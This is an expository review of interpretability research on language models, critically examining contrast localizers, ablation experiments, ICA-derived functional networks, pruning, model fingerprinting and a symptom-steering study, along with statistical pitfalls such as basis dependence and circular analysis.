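In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 11 language models and five vision-language models, which also accept images. The models had between 3 and 90 billion parameters, some much larger than those in the first study. They used the same localizers, with ten stories per condition for theory of mind and 100 problems per condition for arithmetic. For each unit, they averaged the activations over the tokens and calculated Welch's t. They then set the top 1 per cent, the bottom 1 per cent or a random 1 per cent of units to zero, and repeated the random selection 15 times.

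They used three theory of mind benchmarks: the false-belief questions of ToMi, the longer stories of OpenToM (686 questions) and the conversations of FanToM (642 questions). They also tested the language models on MATH, and tested the vision-language models on questions about images from MathVista and MMStar. Every model generated the letter of its answer. AlKhamissi and colleagues had instead compared the probabilities of the possible answers, which still gives a usable score if a damaged model has stopped following instructions.

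On these benchmarks, disabling the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than disabling the bottom units or random ones. On MATH, disabling the bottom units lowered accuracy significantly more than disabling either the top units or random ones. Jamaa and colleagues also found that disabling the top arithmetic units reduced accuracy on all three theory of mind benchmarks more than disabling the top theory of mind units did. They conclude that the results call into question whether contrast localizers identify units that matter for a task.

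The tests had limited power and could have missed a modest advantage for the top units. A paired t test on 11 models reaches p < 0.05 only if the average difference between two ablations is at least 0.67 times the standard deviation of that difference across models. With the five vision-language models, it has to be at least 1.24 times the standard deviation.

The result for the bottom units is less surprising given how they were selected. The paper's main text describes them as the units with the lowest activation during the task, but the appendix defines them as those with the lowest t values. Suppose one unit averages 1 on hard problems and 2 on easy ones, and another averages 0 on both. The first responds to arithmetic but ranks at the bottom because its t is strongly negative. The second is inactive but ranks in the middle because its t is near zero. The bottom units for arithmetic are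 therefore units that respond more to small numbers than to large ones, and a model may well need them for MATH.

The formula in the appendix also has no absolute values around the activations. If the researchers did not take them, the distinction between top and bottom units is partly arbitrary. In the models they used, reversing the sign of a residual-stream coordinate and adjusting the connected weights to match would turn a top unit into a bottom unit without changing the model's outputs. Random units are the more informative comparison, and the top units did not clearly do more damage than those either.

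### More stories and several localizers

A much larger set of stories produced a more positive result. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models use the same internal machinery for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony). They call this idea of shared machinery "functional integration".

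Across 48 models, accuracy on theory of mind tasks correlated with accuracy on pragmatic tasks at 0.68. After controlling for model size and training, a model's theory of mind score also predicted its pragmatic score better than its general language score did. This fits functional integration, but a third ability that both kinds of task require would produce the same pattern.

To look inside the models, the researchers took stories from earlier fMRI studies and had GPT-5 write 100 new ones for each of 14 conditions. The 1,400 stories form four localizer suites:

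- LatentBeliefs contrasts stories about false beliefs and desires with four controls (false photographs, descriptions of people, descriptions of things, and hidden mechanical causes);
- CommunicativeIntent contrasts deceptive and ironic remarks with literal and meaningless ones;
- GameBeliefs contrasts questions about why a player in an economic game made a choice with questions about the outcome;
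- MoralIntent contrasts knowingly harming someone with accidentally harming oneself.

No one has tested the new stories on people in a scanner.

Each suite gave a simple localizer, which pools all target stories and all control stories, and a fifth simple localizer pooled all four suites. Three further localizers were conjunctive. They give each unit the lowest t value from any pairing of a target condition j with a control condition k:

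m = min over j and k of t(target j, control k)

With LatentBeliefs, this means eight comparisons. A unit that responds to any mention of a person would pass the comparison with false photographs but fail the one with descriptions of people.

Tsvilodub and colleagues recorded activations at the last token before the answer in 20 models. They kept units with a significant contrast, up to 1 per cent of the model, and ranked them by absolute t value. As a control, they disabled the same number of units with t values closest to zero. These control units respond similarly in both conditions, unlike the bottom units of Jamaa and colleagues. Each model took only tests on which it had scored above chance when intact, which avoids looking for an ability the model lacks.

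The selection held up fairly well on new stories. In each of ten rounds, the researchers selected units on 90 per cent of the stories and tested them on the rest. The difference was significant in at least eight rounds for the simple localizers and in five to seven for the conjunctive localizers with reported results.

In the main analysis, which averages over all models and localizers, disabling the selected units lowered theory of mind accuracy by 0.25 on the regression's scale (95 per cent credible interval 0.14 to 0.35) and pragmatic accuracy by 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39). These drops were only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than those from the control ablation. If the regression used the usual logit scale, a model that scores 70 per cent when intact would lose about 5.5 percentage points on theory of mind tasks, of which only 1.3 would be specific to the selected units.

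The average also hides large differences between the localizers. In this table, positive numbers mean more damage, and an asterisk marks a 95 per cent interval that excludes zero.

| Localizer | Damage to theory of mind | Excess over control, theory of mind | Excess over control, pragmatics | Damage to general language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameBeliefs | 0.59* | 0.49* | 0.50* | 0.36* |
| LatentBeliefs, simple | 0.34* | 0.27* | 0.22* | 0.20 |
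| LatentBeliefs, conjunctive | 0.26* | 0.14 | 0.15* | 0.18 |
| All four suites | 0.22* | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| MoralIntent | 0.19* | −0.11 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| LatentBeliefs and CommunicativeIntent, conjunctive | 0.14* | −0.04 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| CommunicativeIntent, simple | 0.14* | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| CommunicativeIntent, conjunctive | 0.08 | −0.12 | −0.13* | 0.03 |

Without GameBeliefs, the average excess for theory of mind would be 0.006 instead of 0.06. GameBeliefs is also the only localizer whose units clearly damaged general language, so its large effect may not be specific to reasoning about minds. Its target and control prompts tell the same story and differ only in the question and answers. But the recording comes from the last token before the answer, and in the published example the target answer is about what a player believes, while the control answer is a sum of money.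 Some selected units may therefore just prepare the model to write a clause or a number.

The evidence is better for LatentBeliefs. Ablating the units found by its simple version hurt both theory of mind and pragmatics more than ablating control units did, without a clear effect on language. CommunicativeIntent should be the closest to pragmatics, since it is built from irony and deceit, but ablating its units hurt pragmatic tasks no more than ablating the control units. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this puzzling.

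Functional integration also requires more damage to pragmatics than to general language. The estimated difference was 0.17, but its interval runs from −0.07 to 0.41, so the data do not establish this. They also do not show that language was undamaged, because the interval for that damage reaches 0.35, more than the average damage to theory of mind. The researchers describe their evidence as suggestive.

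They also gave 13 of the models a test of entity tracking, in which a model reads what each of several boxes contains and then completes a sentence about one of them. For most localizers, including both versions of LatentBeliefs and GameBeliefs, disabling the selected units hurt entity tracking most. Following a false-belief story requires remembering where an object was and where it went, so the units may help the model keep track of objects rather than mental states. Performance on verbal and story analogies fell less consistently.

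### Why the results are weak

Ten stories per condition are very few for ranking more than 100,000 units. Suppose a unit's average response to false beliefs is half a standard deviation higher than its response to false photographs. With ten stories per condition, its expected t-value is 1.1. If most other units showed no real difference, noise alone would put the cutoff for the top 1 per cent at about 2.6, and the unit would pass about one time in ten. With 100 stories per condition, it would pass about nine times in ten. AlKhamissi and colleagues suspect that the small number of stories is also why their theory of mind units were scattered across the layers, while the language and arithmetic units clustered.

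Sample size cannot fully explain the results, because the arithmetic localizer used 100 problems per condition and did no better. The localizer that pooled all 1,400 stories also failed to beat its control, while the simple LatentBeliefs localizer beat its own with 600. The choice of contrast seems to matter at least as much as the amount of material.

Comparing hard and easy arithmetic is probably a poor contrast for a language model. Adding large numbers takes more attention for a person, but a transformer performs the same sequence of operations on each token whether the sum is easy or hard, so it may have no general signal for effort. The localizer would also select units that respond to three-digit numbers rather than to difficulty. AlKhamissi and colleagues also included the answers in their prompts, so most of the tokens they averaged over required no arithmetic. Jamaa and colleagues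 suggest adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks. For theory of mind, they suggest adding a second contrast, between 48 stories about pain and 48 matched stories without it, and keeping only the units that both contrasts select.

False-belief stories have a different weakness, which is that a model may answer them by relying on familiar wording. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5, an older model, correctly predicted that someone who read the label would be misled, but often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. If a model answers the localizer's stories this way, the contrast may pick out units that respond to a type of story rather than to what characters believe.

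Where activations are recorded also matters. Both earlier studies averaged them over the whole prompt, although a character's belief may affect only a few tokens. AlKhamissi and colleagues began their theory of mind prompts with the same instructions in both conditions. Because tokens can attend only to earlier ones, the activations for these instructions were identical in every prompt and diluted any difference between the stories. Tsvilodub and colleagues avoided this by using the last token, but they also changed the stories, the control units and the scoring, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one change. All three studies recorded the output of whole layers, and Jamaa and colleagues suggest also looking at the steps inside each layer.

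Averaging can also make an effect of prompt length look like a response to the task. Suppose one of the units with extreme first-token values has a value of 1,000 on the first token and near zero on the rest. Its average would be about 62.5 over a 16-token prompt and 50 over a 20-token prompt. Many models split numbers into single digits, which makes the hard problems longer, so this unit would get a strongly negative t and land among the bottom units. Zeroing it might then harm the model for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. This could explain why zeroing the bottom units hurt performance on MATH, but no one has tested it.

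The remaining possibility is that these models have no separate units for reasoning or for thinking about minds. The overlap with entity tracking suggests this, as does the finding that disabling arithmetic units impaired theory of mind. But Jamaa and colleagues report only half of the comparison needed. Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs the first task more than the second and damage to another region does the reverse. Testing for one here would also require disabling the theory of mind units and measuring performance on mathematics. Even if this test found no double dissociation, the result would apply only to single coordinates of the residual stream, and a study of 46 tasks found separate domains using a different method.

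## Finding networks without a task label

A localizer only works if researchers choose a good contrast, which has proved difficult for reasoning and theory of mind. Other brain imaging methods need no contrast. Researchers scan people while they rest or listen to a story, then group the voxels whose signals rise and fall together. The same methods can group the units of a language model. Much of this work comes from one group, at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, so its results still need independent confirmation.

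### Splitting activations into sources

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that every recorded signal is a sum of contributions from a few hidden sources. Let X be a table of activations with one row per token and one column per unit. The model is

X = AS

With K sources, S has K rows and one column per unit. Each row is a map of every unit's weight in one source. A has one row per token and K columns. Each column is a time course of one source's activity at every token. Researchers keep the units with the largest weights in a map and call them a functional network.

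Suppose there are three neurons and two sources, with the maps (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). The middle neuron has a nonzero weight in both maps. The activations are the sum of the two maps, each multiplied by the activity of its source.

| Token | Activity of source 1 | Activity of source 2 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
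| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

An analyst has only the three neuron columns and must recover both the maps and their time courses, but many combinations fit the data. For example, the maps (2, 2, 3) and (2, 0, −3) produce the same activations if the time courses change to match. At token 1, adding half of each new map gives (2, 1, 0) again.

Spatial ICA chooses between the possible answers by looking for maps that are as independent as possible across units, so that a unit's weight in one map does not help predict its weight in another. A mixture of independent sources usually has a distribution closer to a bell curve than the sources do. The algorithm therefore searches for maps whose weights are distributed least like a bell curve, such as maps with a few large weights and many near zero. Three neurons are far too few to judge the shape of a distribution, but a layer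 has thousands.

Temporal ICA transposes the table and looks for time courses that are independent across tokens, so S holds the time courses and A holds the maps. CanICA, a method for groups of brain scans, is spatial, so its networks are the rows of S. It first reduces the data to K dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and then runs ICA. Spatial ICA suits fMRI because a scan has many more voxels than images. This reason is weaker for a language model because researchers can run it on as many tokens as they like. However, temporal ICA has to treat tokens as samples even though they depend on one another.

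Neither version uses token order. Shuffling the rows of X shuffles the time courses in the same way and leaves the maps unchanged. ICA therefore groups units that are active on the same tokens, whether or not those tokens form a time series.

### Removing the networks and keeping only the networks

*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* applied ICA to the final outputs of the MLPs (9,216 units in GPT-2) in GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ChatGLM3-6B-base. The researchers read the networks from the mixing matrix, A. They extracted ten template networks from 100 samples each of news, encyclopaedia articles, mathematical problems and computer code. They then decomposed another 100 samples of each kind one at a time and counted the networks that resembled a template.

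Two networks counted as similar if they shared more than 20 per cent of the units found in either. Two networks of 30 units would need to share at least 11. By this measure, the researchers found 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen and 19 in ChatGLM. If each sample yielded ten networks, there were about 4,000 networks per model, so almost none recurred in ChatGLM. The researchers suspect that larger models divide their functions more finely and would need more components and longer texts. The data are equally consistent with larger models having few recurring networks of this kind.

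The researchers also disabled the networks. The table gives GPT-2's scores after they fine-tuned it for each task. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD, a question-answering test scored by overlap with the right answer. The figure in brackets is the share of MLP outputs that the model kept.

| Task | Intact | Random 15% disabled | Ten networks disabled (under 2%) | Only the units of 512 networks kept |
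|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 77.8 | 73.8 | 57.7 | 60.9 (15%) |
| MRPC | 79.4 | 79.4 | 73.8 | 81.4 (9%) |
| QQP | 87.6 | 87.2 | 81.0 | 80.5 (7%) |
| SST-2 | 91.6 | 90.8 | 54.4 | 91.6 (15%) |
| MNLI | 68.5 | 68.8 | 60.0 | 52.9 (9%) |
| QNLI | 87.5 | 85.7 | 68.1 | 87.2 (40%) |
| AG News | 86.1 | 84.9 | 55.6 | 86.1 (17%) |
| SQuAD | 34.0 | 31.5 | 13.4 | 34.0 (17%) |

The selected units clearly matter more than random ones, but they may not form ten separate networks. On AG News, a task of sorting articles by topic, the sizes of the ten networks add up to 366 units, while the paper reports 86 distinct units in a ten-network decomposition for this task. If these are the same networks, each unit belongs to about four of them on average. Disabling one network of 36 units lowered accuracy to 57.5 per cent, while disabling another of 37 units left it at 85.4 per cent. This pattern could arise if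 a small core of critical units appears in some networks but not others.

Units with extreme values are obvious candidates for such a core. The paper doesn't mention rescaling individual units, and without this step, units whose outputs vary widely tend to get large weights in many maps. The results for the other two models look like a general breakdown. With ten networks disabled, Qwen scored zero on five of seven tasks and below 2 per cent on the other two. Guessing between two answers would have scored about 50 per cent on several of the seven tasks, so the model had evidently stopped giving valid answers. ChatGLM broke down almost as completely, even though its networks rarely recurred from one text to another.

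The more useful result came from keeping only the networks. GPT-2 came within a tenth of a percentage point of its intact score, or exceeded it, with 8 to 34 per cent of the MLP outputs, depending on the task. The paper's summary figure is about 10 per cent. The researchers left all the attention steps intact, so the model was using more than a tenth of its parts. They report no comparison with keeping the same number of random units, or of the units with the largest outputs. Some of the recovered scores mean little. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, Qwen and ChatGLM both scored 69.13 per cent with anything from 64 to 512 networks. The identical scores suggest that each model gave the same answer for every sentence.

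### Pruning with the networks

In *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) tried to preserve as many networks as possible, whatever their task, whereas Nencka and colleagues had proposed deleting everything outside a task's network. They first rescaled each MLP neuron to the same mean and spread so that neurons with large outputs would not dominate. They then ran CanICA on each layer separately, because a whole model has too many neurons for the method. For every group of 40 text samples, they extracted 128 networks and marked the neurons whose weights in a network passed a threshold. They kept a neuron if any network in any group included it and physically removed the others.

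The table shows average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks, calculated from the published scores. No method retrained the model after pruning. FLAP, an existing method, scores each neuron by how much its output fluctuates. It also adds a constant to compensate for what it removes, so the researchers tested both methods with and without this correction.

| Method | Vicuna-7B, 20% removed | Vicuna-7B, 30% removed | LLaMA-2-7B, 20% removed | LLaMA-2-7B, 30% removed |
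|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 59.2 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.7 |
| CanICA | 54.2 | 50.0 | 52.9 | 48.8 |
| CanICA with correction | 54.3 | 49.0 | 53.7 | 49.4 |
| FLAP without correction | 52.8 | 49.9 | 52.9 | 50.0 |
| FLAP | 53.3 | 50.4 | 53.6 | 50.8 |
| LLM-Pruner | 52.0 | 48.2 | 51.0 | 46.0 |
| Shortened LLaMA | 52.0 | 43.8 | 52.0 | 42.3 |
| SliceGPT | 44.5 | 35.6 | 44.4 | 36.0 |

The new method performs about as well as FLAP. It leads slightly in Vicuna at 20 per cent pruning, but FLAP with its correction leads in both models at 30 per cent. These results don't support the paper's claim that its method outperforms the best existing methods at different pruning rates, although it beats the other three in almost every comparison.

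It is also doubtful that the networks themselves explain the performance. If the same threshold applies to every map, keeping each neuron that passes it at least once is equivalent to ranking neurons by their largest weight in any map, regardless of which neurons belong together. FLAP achieves similar results by scoring neurons individually, although Liu and colleagues criticise other methods for overlooking how neurons work together. Testing whether the networks matter would require removing or keeping whole networks and comparing the results with those from doing the same to scattered neurons of equal weight.

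### Networks as fingerprints

*FNF* uses the networks to tell whether one model derives from another, for instance when a company fine-tunes someone else's model and presents it as its own. The researchers gave both models the same ten encyclopaedia passages and used CanICA to extract 64 networks from each model's layer outputs. For each network and passage, they averaged the activations of the selected units at every token to get a time course. They then computed the rank correlation between each network's time course in one model and each network's in the other, and averaged the correlations over the ten passages. The fingerprint score is the largest of the 4,096 (64 × 64) averages.

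The researchers treat scores above 0.5 as strong.

| Comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat and four models fine-tuned from LLaMA-2 | 0.60–0.96 |
| LLaMA-2 or Vicuna and versions of it with half the parameters removed | 0.50–0.97 |
| Mistral-7B and two larger models built from its weights | 0.57–0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and three other Qwen models | 0.46–0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and three models from other developers | 0.17–0.38 |
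| LLaMA-2-7B-chat and two models with the same architecture, trained from scratch | 0.21–0.30 |

The score stays high after heavy modification. Llemma, one of the fine-tuned models, still scored 0.83 after training on 700 billion more tokens. Renumbering the units doesn't hide a copy either, because the method compares their time courses rather than their positions. REEF, an existing method that compares whole layers, gave the unrelated models Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B a score of 0.86, while the fingerprint gave them 0.26.

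However, a score that suggests shared origin doesn't always mean that one model copied the other's weights. Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.54, close to the 0.57 for Mistral-7B and a model that reuses Mistral's weights. The two Qwen models have layers of different widths, so their similarity probably comes largely from shared training data and vocabulary. The formulas also assume that both models split a text into the same number of tokens, and the paper doesn't explain how it aligns models with different vocabularies.

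A supplementary test separates models of the same width more clearly. For each of LLaMA-2's 64 networks, the researchers averaged the units at the same coordinates in another model and correlated the two time courses. The average correlation was between 0.32 and 0.89 for the fine-tuned models but almost exactly zero for the two trained from scratch. Unlike the main score, this test depends on how the units are numbered, so renumbering them would make it fail.

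### Groups matched to brain networks and groups of texts

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, grouped units using sparse dictionary learning instead of ICA. This method describes each unit's time course as a weighted sum of a few shared patterns, which need not be independent. The researchers extracted 64 patterns from each of four models, BERT and one model from each of the first three Llama generations, and assigned every unit to the pattern with the largest weight.

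The researchers then used the patterns to predict fMRI scans of 59 people who had listened to a story. To match the scans, they averaged activations over the words spoken during each image and convolved the result with the haemodynamic response. The weights of one pattern across all voxels form a brain map, which they compared with 17 known brain networks. Most maps overlapped with several networks, often with more activity in some and less in others. One Llama 3 pattern, for example, was associated with more activity in the language network and less in part of the visual cortex.

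Sun and colleagues also conclude that more advanced models strike a better balance between diversity and consistent specialisation. Part of their evidence comes from maps, found in all four models, in which visual cortex is active and the language network is suppressed. The time courses behind these maps correlated most consistently in Llama 3, where the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.16 to 0.21 in the other models. But Llama 3 had only three such maps, and so only three correlations. The study also used a single story, as its authors acknowledge, and reports no test on a second one.

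Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped units and texts at the same time. They rescaled the activations of each unit in three Qwen2.5 models, took absolute values and averaged them over each text. Their algorithm then places every unit and every text in exactly one of K modules so as to maximise

L = ξ × B

Here ξ is the average activation over all pairs of a unit and a text in the same module. B is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, where a module's size is its number of units times its number of texts. B drops sharply if any module is tiny. The algorithm starts from a standard clustering, moves units one at a time to whichever module raises L most, does the same for texts, and repeats until nothing moves.

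With five modules in the 3-billion-parameter model, the method reached L = 56.9, compared with 34.6 for the best of five standard clustering methods. This is a weak test because the other methods were not designed to maximise L. Yu and colleagues also report that their modules capture more about the meaning of the texts. However, the modules are "decoupled" because the method does not let them overlap. In the example with three neurons, it would have to assign the middle neuron to one source and ignore its role in the other. The researchers describe this restriction as a simplification that captures each unit's primary function.

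### The number of components and the choice of text

Researchers have to choose K, and all these methods return K groups whether or not the model contains K distinct networks. Liu and colleagues pruned Vicuna using different values of K and measured perplexity, where lower is better. It was 22.3 with 10 components, 23.2 with 64, 18.9 with 128, 18.5 with 256 and 20.2 with 512. They suspect that the algorithm didn't converge at 512. Sun and colleagues used 64 patterns for every model, although by their count BERT has 9,216 units and each Llama model has 131,072. They list this as a limitation. The objective that Yu and colleagues maximise can't determine the right K either, because smaller modules lower B. In their smallest model, L fell from 31.4 with five modules to 4.4 with twenty.

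A fingerprint score depends on K, the number of networks. The closely related ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3 scored 0.32 with 10 networks and 0.58 with 64, while the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B scored 0.20 with 10 and 0.38 with 64. The related pair always scored higher at the same K, but its score with 10 networks was lower than the unrelated pair's score with 64. Scores rise with K partly because the score is a maximum, and more networks give more chances of a high correlation. A fixed cutoff such as 0.5 is therefore valid only for a particular K.

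The score also depends on text length. LLaMA-2-7B-chat and Llemma scored 0.87 on encyclopaedia passages but 0.44 on film-review sentences of about ten tokens, which are too short for reliable correlations. Random tokens still gave 0.74, so the networks that identify a model's origin don't depend on meaningful text. They may reflect simpler properties, such as the current token or its position in the text.

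Without a task label, it is hard to say what a component does. In Qwen2.5-3B, one of the ten templates matched 64 networks from computer code and none from the other three kinds of text. It might support programming, or it might respond to brackets and line breaks. ICA can show that certain units vary together and that the pattern recurs on new text, and it can compress a large table of activations into a few dozen time courses. To identify a component's function, researchers need a separate experiment that varies one property of the text while holding the others constant.

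### Feeding a model's answers back over 50 steps

None of these methods depends on the order of the data. In *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built a sequence in which order does matter. They borrowed a theory from psychiatry that symptoms cause one another and can trap a person in a loop. For example, guilt could lead to low mood, low mood to hopelessness, and hopelessness to more guilt.

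They started with a supervised method. They chose six symptoms of depression and six of mania and had language models write and label sentences that express them. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, and used the labels to tie one direction to each symptom. The weight on that direction measures how strongly a sentence expresses the symptom. Adding the direction to the model's activations as it writes, called steering, makes it express the symptom.

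At every step, the model answered 30 questions about itself, such as whether it tends to feel guilty when accused. The prompt for each question contained the other 29 questions with the model's answers from the previous step, in random order. It left out the model's earlier answer to the same question so that the model couldn't simply repeat it. In steps 1 to 25, the researchers steered one symptom, but only during the four questions most related to it. They also did this in three preliminary steps to give the effect a strong start. They didn't steer in steps 26 to 50.

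The researchers ran this on 12 models and report mainly on Qwen3-32B. Steering one symptom of depression gradually raised the others, and the same happened with mania. Many of the raised values persisted after step 25. The researchers also calculated rank correlations between each symptom at one step and every symptom at the next, which were positive within depression and within mania and mostly negative between the two. An algorithm for inferring causes from time series found a similar structure, with loops inside each group. Larger models had stronger correlations and more links.

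The protocol limits carry-over between steps because each prompt contains only the answers from the step before. This limit applies to the full answers, not to the 12 symptom scores that summarise them. An answer may contain details that no score captures, such as a story about a past failure, and these could affect scores two steps later. An analysis that allows only one-step links between the scores could then attribute the effect to the wrong symptom. The simple correlations can also reflect shared trends, since two symptoms that both rise under steering will correlate even if neither affects the other.

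The persistence is not very surprising, since a model that merely stayed consistent with its prompt would also show it. The model keeps no memory between steps, so whatever persists must pass through the 29 answers in the prompt. By step 25, many of these express the same mood, and each answer can draw on four others about the same aspect (for mood, these include energy and motivation). The instructions also tell the model that it is capable of subjective experience and ask it to describe that experience.

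Lee and colleagues argue against this explanation with a separate test. They asked models to respond normally after prompts that activated either one symptom or several. In larger models, the instruction reduced the symptoms less when several were active. If the models were merely being consistent, the researchers expected it to reduce them less when only one was active, because a prompt with a single symptom is more coherent. Most models below 4 billion parameters did show that pattern. However, a prompt with several related symptoms might give a stronger impression of a depressed speaker, which a consistent model would be less likely to drop. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't ruled out every alternative, and they don't claim that the models suffer. Running the same loop with a harmless trait, such as enthusiasm for sport, would show whether symptoms of depression and mania persist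 any more than other subjects do.

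## What a difference in activation does and does not show

Whatever method researchers use to find a group of units, they usually conclude that it is the model's network for something, such as language, arithmetic or pathology. Their evidence is that the units' activation differs between texts. The conclusion also depends on what else differed between the texts, which numbers in the model count as units, how they chose the units, and what the same analysis would find in a model without any such network.

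### What a contrast subtracts

A contrast cancels whatever two conditions share and keeps everything else. In the Galactica experiment, the pathology prompts differed from the control prompts in subject, in vocabulary ("biopsy", "staining") and probably in register, since medical prose is more technical than a random mixture of topics. But Galactica's task in both conditions was to continue a text. Nencka and colleagues didn't ask the model to do anything comparable to what pathologists do when they examine tissue to work out what is wrong with a patient.

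Researchers could separate vocabulary, register and subject with texts in which these don't go together.

| Text | Pathology words | Technical register | Subject is pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pathology prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same content in everyday words (a doctor checks whether a lump will spread) | No | No | Yes |
| The same words in other senses (a prison cell, tissue paper, a stained shirt) | Yes | No | No |
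| Technical prose about geology | No | Yes | No |

A unit that tracks the subject should respond to the texts in the top two rows but not to those in the bottom two.

To find units for an operation, such as diagnosis, researchers would have to vary the operation separately from the subject. They could show the model a pathology report or a geological survey, then ask it either to identify something (the disease or the rock) or to repeat the last sentence. Because tokens can attend only to earlier ones, the activations for the report itself are the same under both instructions, and any difference must arise from the instruction onwards. With ȳ for a unit's mean activation, the relevant contrast is an interaction:

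(ȳ_pathology, identify − ȳ_pathology, repeat) − (ȳ_geology, identify − ȳ_geology, repeat)

Subtracting within each bracket cancels the response of units that respond only to the subject, and subtracting one bracket from the other cancels the response of units that respond equally to any request to identify something. The remaining difference is specific to identifying diseases.

Simple subtraction also assumes that adding one ingredient to a task leaves the processing of the others unchanged, an assumption neuroscientists call pure insertion. A network's nonlinear steps can easily violate it. Suppose an MLP neuron outputs max(0, s + o − 1), where s is 1 for pathology texts and o is 1 for requests to identify something, and each is 0 otherwise. The neuron outputs 1 only when both are present. A researcher who compares the two instructions using pathology texts will find the neuron and might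 call it an identification unit, but the same comparison using geology texts will miss it. Another researcher who compares the two subjects might call it a pathology unit. The interaction contrast shows that the neuron responds to the combination.

### Which numbers count as units

Suppose the residual stream had only two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. In the "on" condition, x₁ is higher by 2 on average and x₂ is unchanged. Both have a standard deviation of 1 and vary independently, and there are 20 texts per condition. Now describe the same vectors using axes turned by 45 degrees:

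y₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, y₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

The difference of 2 in x₁ becomes a difference of 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 in both new coordinates, while the standard deviations stay at 1.

| Coordinates | t of unit 1 | t of unit 2 | Active units if the threshold is 4 | Active units if the threshold is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 0 |

The information is the same, because x₁ = (y₁ + y₂)/√2 recovers the original value exactly. But the number of active units changes from one to either two or zero, depending on the threshold.

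The same is true of real models. If R is a rotation and a later layer multiplies the vector x by a matrix W, replacing x with Rx and W with WRᵀ leaves the result unchanged, because RᵀR is the identity and so WRᵀRx = Wx. With matching changes to the other weights, the model gives the same outputs. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a random rotation would spread an effect in one coordinate across all of them, leaving roughly 1/64 of it in each. If the coordinates were equally noisy, a t-statistic of 30 would fall to about 0.5.

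A localizer that keeps the top 1 per cent of coordinates depends on a basis, the choice of axes that defines the coordinates. The original basis may still have a special role, because a few coordinates have extreme values, which shows that training does not treat all directions alike. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper about false discoveries in research on neural networks, recommends random rotations of the residual stream as a baseline that takes little compute. In a localizer study, researchers could select and disable 1 per cent of the rotated coordinates in the same way. If this did as much damage as disabling the original units, the result would provide little evidence about those particular units.

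MLP neurons are less open to this objection because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. For example, a function that sets negative numbers to zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) as above, we get (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so rotating the neurons, unlike renumbering them, would change what the model computes.

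But a single MLP neuron need not stand for a single thing. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. Three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

pathology = (1, 0), law = (−0.5, 0.87), cooking = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the feature's corresponding coordinate, adding the products and setting negative totals to zero. For a text about pathology, this gives 1 for pathology and 0 for the other two features. This works well if the features rarely occur together. If law and cooking are both present, their vectors add up to (−1, 0), and each gets a reading of 0.5 instead of 1.

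In this example, both units differ in activation between pathology and law, but only the first differs between pathology and an equal mixture of law and cooking. The set of "pathology units" therefore depends on the control texts, even though the representation of pathology stays the same. Nencka and colleagues suggest that overlapping networks could let a model encode more information through superposition. If so, an overlap between two of their networks would not necessarily mean that the subjects have anything in common.

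### Choosing and scoring units on the same data

Even with a good contrast, researchers overestimate the response of the selected units if they measure it on the same texts they used to select them. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) call this "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. It distorts both the estimated size of an effect and its significance test unless the test is independent of the selection. They applied common brain-imaging analyses to noise that contained none of the effects in question and found that spurious ones could appear.

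A simulation on the website of MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, uses four conditions to illustrate the problem. The simulated region responds equally to A and B and not at all to C and D. Choosing the voxels by the contrast A − D and then testing A − B on the same data gives a significant difference (p < 0.01), although the true difference is zero. The false difference disappears when the voxels are chosen using independent data.

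The reason is that the noise in A enters both contrasts. If each condition's average has independent noise with variance σ², then

Cov(ε_A − ε_D, ε_A − ε_B) = Var(ε_A) = σ²

Each contrast has variance 2σ², so their errors correlate at 0.5. If the measured A − D difference in the selected voxels is two standard deviations above its true value, the measured A − B difference will be one standard deviation too high on average. The same kind of bias would arise if researchers chose units by comparing false-belief stories with false-photograph stories, then reused the same false-belief stories to test whether the units respond more strongly to false beliefs than to true ones.

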